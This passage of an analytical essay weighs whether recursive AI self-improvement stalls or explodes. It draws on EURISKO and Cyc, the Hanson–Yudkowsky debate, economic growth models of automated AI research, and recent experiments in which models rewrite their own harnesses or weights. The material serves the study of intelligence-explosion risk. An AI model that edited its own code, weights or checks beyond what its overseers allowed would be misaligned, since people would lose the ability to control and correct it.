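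Lenat blamed a lack of knowledge. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that researchers could get only so far with "empty AIR", short for architecture, implementation and representation, before someone had to supply the content. Hanson found this plausible, and argued in a post called "I Heart Cyc" that if architecture matters less than people think, an intelligence explosion driven by better architecture is less likely. He doubted that one team could race ahead of everyone else through a clever redesign. This isn't an argument against self-improvement in general. Lenat expected learning to speed up as Cyc grew, and Hanson thought that AI might make the whole world economy grow very quickly.

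Others think that every such loop runs into a limit. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes and disputes this passage. It also quotes Chollet's observation that such systems tend to improve along a straight line or an S-curve. An S-curve levels off, but a straight line, which corresponds to k = 1, keeps rising.

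*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes and rejects an older version of this view, which its supporters call the "bootstrap fallacy". They hold that no machine can improve itself without limit, because every attempt so far has stalled at a low level. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the more general ones "learned" only when someone programmed them. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, reached the same limit as AM and EURISKO.

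Lenat's figures for AM suggest how a program might use up its initial stock of ideas. He estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. A program with 250 heuristics should therefore make about 250 discoveries and then stop. If it can also discover heuristics, it will keep going only if each heuristic leads to at least one more on average. In mathematics, EURISKO found about 200 interesting concepts, of which just 11 were heuristics. If AM's ratio of about one discovery per heuristic also held for EURISKO, each heuristic would have led to about 11/200 = 0.055 new ones. This mixes figures from two programs, so it isn't a measurement of k, but it suggests that such a program might fall far short of replacing the heuristics it uses up.

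The remaining explanation is that the designs were at fault, particularly their reliance on hand-written symbols. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that search and learning with more computing power keep outperforming methods built on human insight. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) quotes him as saying that the lesson still applies and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". In the same article, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says Cyc was an attempt to turn common sense into mathematics, which is "almost surely a bad idea".

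Neither Sutton nor Kaelbling was talking about self-improvement, so their arguments don't by themselves show that a learned system wouldn't stall. Sutton's lesson also fits Cyc better than EURISKO, which started from hand-written rules but relied heavily on search and learning. Many researchers don't accept the lesson in its strong form. In a survey by the field's main professional association, the vast majority of members said neural networks alone won't reach human-level intelligence. The best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves.

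### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The exchange about EURISKO and Cyc began when Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had explained EURISKO's stall without considering Lenat's own explanation. Yudkowsky replied with only the titles of five earlier posts. Hanson's complaint was fair, because Lenat knew the program better than anyone. But Lenat's explanation was untested, and he had given different ones before.

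Yudkowsky then argued that Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string to see what it could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as ever, but Cyc could do little more than count and check some simple logic. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person says or hears with a random one would destroy their ability to converse, so this was a terrible test of knowledge.

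Hanson had the stronger argument on this point. A language model receives words as arbitrary numbers and learns from the patterns among them, so it starts in roughly the condition Yudkowsky's test would create. Yet it learns a good deal about the world. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc had poor prospects, but its arbitrary symbols were not a sufficient reason to think so.

His comparison of Cyc with a chimpanzee was stronger. People can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but they can't explain the fact to it, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. A system can do little with a fact if it lacks the machinery to use it. Hanson replied that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good ability to start with. That was a reasonable defence of trying Cyc, but it didn't show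 that adding facts would eventually produce the missing machinery.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, Hanson repeated that EURISKO had stalled because "it just didn't know very much". Yudkowsky pointed out that by then Lenat had spent years supplying knowledge, and Cyc still didn't seem to work even as well as EURISKO. Hanson said nobody had known how much knowledge was enough, so apparently Cyc didn't have enough yet. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's theory wasn't quite unfalsifiable but had become "incrementally more and more falsified".

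A few days later, Hanson wrote that Cyc might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. The format of knowledge is its representation, which Guha and Lenat had counted as part of the "empty AIR". If format can determine whether a large store of knowledge is useful, that weakens the claim that architecture is overrated.

Hanson's last step was to infer from the importance of knowledge that one AI was unlikely to race ahead. Yudkowsky objected that this inference also requires there to be "no master trick to learning or producing content". Whoever found such a trick could acquire knowledge much faster than everyone else. Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small gains, which leak to competitors. Language models support part of each argument. Training a neural network to predict text turned out to be a fairly general way of acquiring knowledge,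 but many companies soon learned to do it.

### Whose predictions held up

Both men made other predictions during the debate, some of which we can now check.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | No, it was hopeless with its current architecture | Yes, and serious AI projects should want to import its knowledge | The leading AI systems were built without it |
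| How much would hardware matter? | A mind of human ability might run on a desktop computer from 2008 | Future abilities would come mainly from knowledge and computing power | Progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power |
| Could AI systems share what they learn? | Only with difficulty, because their designs differ so much | Yes, because designs would converge | Most leading systems use the same kind of neural network, and improvements spread widely |
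| Would AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | A good architecture could do without much of it | It would be vital | AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing |

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, while Hanson did better on hardware and sharing. The last question is harder to judge. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as only slight evidence against his view, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much knowledge.

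People who have reread the debate also disagree about what Hanson predicted. Some take his main claim to be that knowledge and computing power matter more than clever design, which language models seem to confirm. Others think he admired Cyc because he expected general ability to require a lot of separate engineering for different skills. On that reading, a fairly simple network that learns many skills from raw text is close to the opposite of what he expected. In a comment on "I Heart Cyc", Hanson wrote that AIs able to use Cyc "should be feasible well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing. That prediction, which was wrong, supports the second reading.

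Whether progress would come from a few big insights or many small ones is similarly hard to settle. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, was one fairly simple idea. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to hundreds of smaller changes. Either side can cite this history as support because neither said in advance what would count as a big insight. None of these results tests whether a self-improvement loop compounds.

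### How much one stall can show

To judge how much the failures imply, we need to define a general limit. Suppose it means that k falls below 1 in any self-improving system, whatever its design, before the system far exceeds human ability. The definition has to include a level of ability because physics will eventually stop every self-improvement loop, and one that stopped only after far exceeding human ability would still be an intelligence explosion.

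A stall is evidence for this limit only to the extent that it would have been less likely without one. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose we start out 50% confident that there is a limit, and that a project has a 0.99 chance of stalling if there is. If it had a 0.95 chance of stalling anyway, our confidence after seeing it stall should be

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.51.

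The stall barely changes our confidence that there is a limit, because we expected a stall either way. If the chance of stalling without a limit were only 0.6, the same formula would put that confidence at 62%. The likelihood ratios of independent projects multiply, so four stalls would be (0.99 / 0.6)⁴ ≈ 7.4 times as likely with a limit as without one, which would raise our confidence to 88%.

| Chance of a stall without a general limit | Confidence in a limit after one stall | After four independent stalls |
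|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 51% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 88% |

Most of the disagreement over EURISKO is about which row applies. Yudkowsky's explanation belongs in the top row. He wrote that the stall "should not really be too surprising", since the program started out far below human intelligence. But he wrote this more than twenty years later, when it was easy to find a stall unsurprising. Lenat built EURISKO hoping that discovering new heuristics would keep it going, so he would presumably have chosen a lower row. He may have been too optimistic, but his expectation is a reason not to put the chance at 0.95 just because we know what happened.

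### Why four failures are not four tests

The 88% figure also depends on the projects being independent, and they clearly weren't. Lenat led both EURISKO and Cyc, and designed Cyc in response to EURISKO's stall. All the main projects relied heavily on rules or other symbols that people had defined. They also had very little computing power by current standards. Lenat and Brown recalled repeatedly changing AM's representation to save a few hundred memory cells.

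Hanson unintentionally supported the same point in 2011, when he cited a common view among older AI researchers that supposedly new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He took this as a sign that powerful new designs are rare. But if the older researchers were right, the field had tried only a small part of the range of possible designs, and its failures are weaker evidence about the rest.

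The possibility of a shared flaw changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose that, if there is no general limit, there is an even chance that all four projects have the same flaw. Suppose also that each project has a 0.99 chance of stalling if they do and a 0.21 chance if they don't. Each project's overall chance of stalling is still 0.6, as in the calculation that gave 88%.

| Possibility | Confidence before | Chance that all four stall | Confidence after |
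|---|---|---|---|
| General limit | 50% | 0.96 | 67% |
| No limit, but a shared flaw | 25% | 0.96 | 33% |
| No limit and no shared flaw | 25% | 0.002 | Under 0.1% |

The four stalled projects make the last possibility very unlikely. But a general limit is still twice as likely as a shared flaw, as it was at the start, because we would expect all four to stall in either case. A hundred more projects with the same flaw wouldn't change this. Only a project without the flaw could help to tell the two apart, so language models are a more informative test than another system like Cyc would be.

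Counting even four of the failures as evidence of a limit on recursive self-improvement is generous. OpenCog and Cyc never began the stage that would have tested for a limit, so their failures were about equally likely whether or not one exists and should barely change our confidence that it does. Soar's stalls are also weak evidence, because its learning mechanism, chunking, couldn't redesign Soar.

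That leaves EURISKO, and even its results are uncertain. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* pointed out that nobody had confirmed them and asked whether the program was a "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. If most of EURISKO's success came from Lenat's nightly corrections, there was hardly a self-improvement loop to stall. If we count it as one reasonably good test anyway, our confidence in a general limit rises only slightly, from an arbitrary starting figure of 50% to between 51% and 62%, depending on how surprising the stall should have been.

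### What to compare it with

The calculation so far uses AI programs as the comparison, but people have proposed many others. Hanson compared a possible intelligence explosion with the three events he thought had caused sudden, lasting increases in the growth rate of human capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. These events were very rare, and the gains were shared more equally each time. He called them a useful but weak guide.

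Hanson's other comparison was with Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s developed the computer mouse, hypertext and other tools, partly to help them build better tools. Their inventions were years ahead of their time, but the team didn't become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse doesn't design better mice. People still had to do most of the work, so k was well below 1.

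Hall's comparisons suggest that a search need not exhaust its starting material. Evolution continued past single-celled life, so there must be some way to keep a search productive as its products become more complex. Hall found science even more persuasive, because the scientific community keeps changing its assumptions and has no obvious upper limit, even though individual scientists become set in theirs. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but probably takes a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. EURISKO was far below that level, so Hall would expect it to stall.

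Even people who choose the same comparison can disagree about what happened in it. Chollet and *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* both use civilisation as an example, but Chollet thought its progress was roughly linear, while the paper argues that it is already exponential.

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. He preferred to ask how a particular system would work. Hanson replied that new concepts are easy to fit to the past, and that it is safer to start with ones that have already helped researchers on related problems. His advice is good, and his economic reasoning did well on whether AI designs would converge, but the advice doesn't tell us which comparison to use for k. The most relevant features for that choice are who makes the changes, how well they can choose them, and whether the changes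 help them make better ones. EURISKO resembles current systems in the last respect, but its improver was very different.

### Excuses and failed forecasts

This reasoning could let a believer in self-improvement dismiss every failure as "not a real test", on the grounds that EURISKO was too weak, Cyc had too little knowledge and OpenCog never started. Hanson's defence of Cyc had this weakness, since nobody had said how much knowledge would be enough.

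An excuse for a project's failure is reasonable if it names a condition that a later system could meet. "EURISKO's improver was too weak" is such an excuse, because someone can repeat the experiment with a stronger improver. If language models run a similar loop and it stalls in the same way, that excuse would no longer be reasonable. Anyone who says a project was no test of self-improvement also can't treat its early successes as evidence that self-improvement works.

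Sceptics also need to say roughly when or at what level a loop will stall, because "every loop stalls eventually" is compatible with any amount of progress. But a critic can reject an argument without proving the opposite conclusion. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, we shouldn't accept invalid arguments for that conclusion. The scenario Chollet was rejecting begins with an AI slightly better than humans at general problem solving, so the old cognitive architecture projects can't settle that dispute.

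The dates that Cyc and OpenCog missed are also evidence about how reliable developers' forecasts are. These forecasts came from people who believed in their projects and had to attract money or volunteers. If a project leader would predict an imminent breakthrough with probability 0.9 when one was coming and 0.8 when it wasn't, the prediction should raise our confidence in a breakthrough only from 50% to 53%. The missed dates are a good reason to treat similar predictions by AI companies as weak evidence and to rely on measurements instead.

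Failed forecasts can also count against the theory behind them. Lenat's theory became less believable when Cyc passed the threshold at which he had originally expected it to start teaching itself, without doing so. But this is evidence more about hand-entered knowledge than about self-improvement.

Sceptics' forecasts haven't been reliable either. Hall thought that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which is hard to reconcile with how soon language models became useful for programming. In 2009, a commenter on the proposal to rebuild EURISKO saw no reason for alarm "anytime soon", pointing to a respected paper in which a simulated monkey learned its way around a five-by-five playroom. The weakness of AI programs at the time was a poor guide to what they could do fifteen years later.

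### Observations that would separate the explanations

The debate was hard to judge partly because neither side had specified what evidence would count against its position. For current systems, we can specify such evidence in advance.

| Explanation | Observations in its favour | Observations against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak improver | In the same loop with the same budget, more capable models achieve a higher k | Much more capable models raise the first gain but leave k unchanged |
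| Too little knowledge | New data and experience make a model a better improver, while redesigns add little | A redesign makes a model a much better improver without any new data |
| General limit | Gains shrink in much the same way across different models, evaluators and tasks | Swap tests show steady or growing gains over many rounds at constant cost |
| Hand-written symbols | Learned systems keep improving where symbolic ones stalled, even when they aren't especially capable | Learned systems stall for the same reasons, such as corrupted scoring or an exhausted simulator |

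If a loop that uses a powerful language model avoids EURISKO's problems, that result alone won't show whether it succeeded because the model is a stronger improver or because the loop doesn't depend on hand-written rules. Running the same loop with small and large language models would help distinguish these explanations. If only the large models keep improving, the improver's strength is probably the reason, but if the small ones do too, the change of design is the better explanation.

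Newer models also tend to have both more data and more capability, so a rise in k wouldn't show which was responsible. Researchers would have to vary them separately, for example by giving a model new research results to learn from without changing its design.

Evidence against a general limit has to cover many rounds, because loops with k slightly above and slightly below 1 look alike at first. It also has to include costs. If a company spends ten times as much on each round as on the last to get the same gain, the steady gain may reflect its budget rather than a better improver.

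The most extreme predictions have growth heading towards infinity within a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this requires the generation time (how long each round of improvement takes) to approach zero quickly. If each new model still takes months to train, that kind of explosion isn't under way. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so a long generation time wouldn't by itself show that self-improvement was stalling.

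## Whether theory predicts that every self-improving system stalls

A general limit on self-improvement would need a cause that applies to any design. The obvious candidate is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. AI researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Several groups have used a standard equation from the economics of innovation to ask whether AI that does AI research could offset the growing difficulty.

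### Returns to research

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given computer can do with it, and let R be research effort. The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) · R^c.

The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The exponent c describes how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

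If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(c−b). Progress speeds up if the ratio c/b, usually called r, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with c = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

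With c = 0.8 and b = 1, r is 0.8, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings take just over six years. In this model, an r below 1 slows software improvement but never stops it, and A eventually passes any level, however low r is. A loop with a constant gain factor below 1, by contrast, has a ceiling.

The fast case can't continue for long either, since A would become infinite after about 19 months. The ninth doubling would take only two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. The speed also depends on c as well as r. A c of 1.40 implies that doubling the research workforce would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, which is surprising if researchers get in each other's way. With c = 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

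Yudkowsky posed much the same problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He argues for a fizzle on the grounds that many searches need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If 1,000 units of work yield log₂(1,000), or about 10 units of improvement, then reinvesting those 10 raises the yield by only about 0.014. His argument for an explosion is that human evolution apparently didn't need exponentially more selection for each large gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky admits that this is greatly oversimplified, and it is indirect evidence about software. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and specify what historical evidence would contradict it. The newer work comes closer to doing this by estimating r from data.

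### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

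Other estimates of r come from different fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relies on computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues used chess programs in 2024.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
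|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI models, mainly the computing needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all but one of the ranges include values below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more confident that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, giving a range of 1 to 4. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats such growth as plausible but the evidence as inconclusive, and these figures don't support a much stronger conclusion.

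The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. Chan and colleagues point out a more serious bias. Computing grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on the added computing power. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of computing. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them might raise r.

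Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher, so that enough first-year students could replace the best scientist. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a computer can run, from capability, which determines the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks. Progress speeds up only if the returns on both are above 1.

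For capability, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Efficiency is therefore the likelier bottleneck. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. The inputs only span the published estimates, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

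### When computing is fixed

The term "research effort" has so far covered only thinking. But AI researchers also have to run experiments, and a company can't double its number of computers as quickly as it can copy a program.

Suppose effort depends equally on the number of AI researchers, L, and a fixed supply of computing for experiments, C, so that R = √(L · C). Since L still grows with A, R grows only as the square root of A. In the fast case this halves the effect of c from 1.40 to 0.70. The growth rate then varies as A^(0.70−1.01), or A^−0.31, so growth slows as A rises instead of speeding up. If extra researchers are useless without extra computing, R doesn't grow at all and growth slows far more.

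| Case | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.39, computing no obstacle | 4.5 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| r = 0.8, computing no obstacle | 4.5 months | 14 months | 6 years |
| r = 1.39, researchers and fixed computing count equally | 4.5 months | 25 months | 9 years |
| r = 1.39, extra researchers useless without more computing | 4.5 months | 100 years | 200 years |

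Which row is closest to reality depends on how well AI companies can substitute thinking for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so limited computing power need not hold back self-improvement. Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the leading AI models, and there substitution is almost impossible, as in the last row. Both models used the same data, so the difference in results comes from the assumption about experiments. Their data on wages and research computing were also limited.

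Better algorithms also let the same computers run more experiments, according to a summary of Eth and Davidson's paper. If the number of experiments doubles whenever A doubles, the supply of experiments isn't fixed. But Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't help if experiments have to keep pace with the leading models, because the same efficiency gains apply to both.

The answer therefore depends largely on how much small experiments can reveal about large models. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Yet the transformer gives large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains with little, so a laboratory limited to small experiments might have underrated it. Yudkowsky's paper suggests one reason limited computing power might become less of an obstacle. Unlike a pile of uranium, a capable AI could respond to the shortage by looking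 for methods that need fewer experiments. Nobody has measured how much that would help.

### Learning from one's own output

Another argument for a stall concerns information. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a language model can't produce a better successor just by writing training material for it, however much it writes.

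A language model gives each possible text a probability. Call the current model's probabilities Q and its successor's R (no longer research effort). If the successor learns only to predict texts sampled from Q, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unavoidable uncertainty in the texts and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. The second term is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy.

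In practice the copy is usually worse, because a finite sample misses rare texts. In a simple version where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N items, each generation loses, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity. With samples of 100, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

Outside data can prevent this, even in shrinking amounts. Suppose it makes up 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on. The initial error then falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of its original size, and continues toward zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues therefore think it is too strong to claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed minimum.

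They also ran a small test in which a program had to identify the hidden rule behind a sequence of ones and zeros. It started with eight digits and received one more in each of 14 rounds. When the program supplied the extra digits itself, it predicted later digits with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 99% when the extra digits came from the true sequence, and to 100% when the program could also choose which digit to check. In all three versions, the program's rule fitted every digit it had accepted, so checking for internal consistency would not have revealed the failure. The correct rule was always among the candidates, which made the test easier.

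The argument assumes a closed loop, in which the same model supplies the examples, sets the target and judges the results. Few serious attempts at self-improvement work this way. When an AI writes a faster program, the program can be timed, and when it writes a formal proof, a proof checker can verify it. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who won. Zenil and colleagues explicitly exempt all of these, and an AI scientist that ran its own experiments would be exempt too, even without human involvement. Their argument does apply to a model that trains on its own essays and grades them itself.

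The harder problem is that outside tests are usually narrow. A chess result can't show whether a scientific theory is true, and EURISKO ran short of things to try in one simulated game. A system that keeps moving into new fields needs new tests, and if it designs them itself, it may start to reward its own mistakes. This makes open-ended self-improvement difficult, but Zenil and colleagues don't prove that it is impossible.

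Their remedy is "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing their consequences. This partly reverses the usual lesson of the symbolic projects. A person or program could check Cyc's explicit statements one at a time, but Cyc had no way to produce them without people and no outside test for most of them. A language model that writes and runs programs can both produce explicit statements without people and test them, at least in programming. Zenil and colleagues count any neural network that does this as a symbolic model builder, so their conclusion doesn't support going back to hand-written rules.

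Their evidence that explicit models are necessary is weaker than their evidence for outside checks. In another test, methods that searched a list of possible rules predicted new digits with up to 75% accuracy, compared with 54% for a small neural network. But the list contained the correct rule, and the network had learned from only 16 digits.

### A threshold of self-knowledge

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (July 2026) proposed in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that self-improvement loops level off because the systems in them don't have good enough information about themselves. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine can build only simpler machines unless it exceeds a certain complexity, in which case it can build its equal or better. His self-copying machine carried a blueprint of itself,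 which it both followed and copied.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the equivalent for AI is introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own operation and work out what to change. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with access to their own full code can exist. Zhang and colleagues use it to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version of itself. They conjecture that only a system with this structure can keep improving itself without human intervention.

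The theory does prove a narrower result. A finite system that can make any chosen edit to any part of itself must contain a description of its whole working body and a mechanism for reading that description. The proof assumes that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system works out each edit itself. Outside rewards don't break these assumptions, because they help the system choose an edit but don't give it the access needed to make that edit.

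Current systems don't meet the first assumption. A coding agent can open the files that contain its harness, and a company stores the training code and weights (the learned numbers) of its models where engineers and other programs can read them. Zhang and colleagues accept that no internal blueprint is necessary in such cases, but say that the system then isn't fully autonomous. That is a reasonable use of "autonomous", but a self-improvement loop can depend on stored files and still speed up. If we count the whole company as the system, it already has much of its own blueprint.

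The theorem also concerns the ability to edit everything, which a system doesn't need in order to improve. Lenat stopped EURISKO from editing part of its own code because full access was damaging the program. Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee progress either. Zhang and colleagues prove that their program can eventually turn into any other program, but their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, good or bad.

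In their survey of current language models, Zhang and colleagues found only "quasi-introspection". Models can partly predict their own behaviour and mistakes, but studies conflict on whether they have any information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. When a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, improvement sometimes levels off after a few rounds. The cause might be a missing self-model or the lack of an outside check, and Zhang and colleagues don't test one explanation against the other.

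### What remains to be measured

None of these arguments proves that every self-improving system stalls before it far exceeds human ability. The information argument rules out improvement by pure self-imitation, and the introspection theorem applies only to systems that must recover their own code from within. The growth models allow either outcome. Physical limits guarantee that r will eventually fall below 1, and growth in finite systems usually follows an S-curve. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

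Most of the open questions are therefore about quantities. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the model's other inputs together.

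In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine such measurements by estimating the percentage by which a 1% increase in each quantity in a loop raises the next, then multiplying the results. If AI that is 1% better raised research output by 0.6%, and each 1% of extra output made AI 1.2% better, the original 1% improvement would lead to a further improvement of only 0.72%. They also separate skill at AI research from skill at other work, because a loop might improve the first without improving the second much. Their rough calculation in September 2026 suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or computing, but were getting stronger.

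## Experiments in which current models improve AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have built many small self-improvement loops around language models. In most of them, a language model is the improver and a set of test problems is the evaluator. These loops are the closest we have to a rerun of EURISKO with a much stronger improver, and they provide some of the measurements the theory lacks.

### Changes to the harness

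The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own harness, while the language model inside it stays the same. In each round, one agent from an archive of earlier versions changes its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming problems. The archive includes versions with mediocre scores because they may lead to better ones. The paper reports that the share of real software problems the agent solved rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds.

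The design assumes that a better programmer is also better at improving its own code, which isn't always true. Chen and colleagues cite a study of similar agents in which an agent's own score could differ from how well its descendants did.

AIDE², from the company Weco, uses a more direct test of research ability. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve some code toward a measurable goal within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's own code and past grades and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks, such as training models and improving other agents' harnesses. AIDE² grades its solutions on data the agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if the average grade beats the best so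 far.

In one run, AIDE² worked unattended for eight days, tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The changes were sensible engineering. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its history instead of the whole record, which made its typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. But Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes caused the gains. One new rule, meant to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent picked.

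The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress, because noise alone would lead a loop to accept about four of 99 useless rewrites. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four, so the three runs averaged 4.3, about what noise would produce.

The tests on other benchmarks are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues took agents from the run with seven accepted rewrites and tested them on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the changes. The final agent beat the initial one on all four, and matched or beat Weco's human-built agent. One benchmark involved improving a weather-forecasting model, which was unlike any of the tasks in the loop.

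However, Weco's human-built agent proposed every rewrite in this run. To test whether a discovered agent would do this better, Srikanth and colleagues started six runs of 50 steps from the version that AIDE² had reached at step 47. That version proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built agent proposed them in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

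Both averages are also very close to the original run's 0.778. This may mean that a better harness can't raise the grade much further on these tasks with the same language model.

### Changes to weights and training data

Other experiments change the model itself. In SEAL (2025), a language model writes its own training examples and chooses some of the training settings, and an ordinary training procedure then updates its weights. SEAL rewards the model for examples that lead to better results. In one test, the model had to learn the contents of a passage and answer questions without seeing it again. It answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% after two rounds of learning to write better examples. But *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that SEAL discards the updated weights after each episode, so the model that has learned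 the passage doesn't write the next update.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training procedure. They gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice maths problems. The model could write short programs to inspect and change the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times per session to test the results.

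In one session, the model found that about 80% of its answers hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference. Its first edits, in a late layer, made things worse. A small edit in an early layer raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

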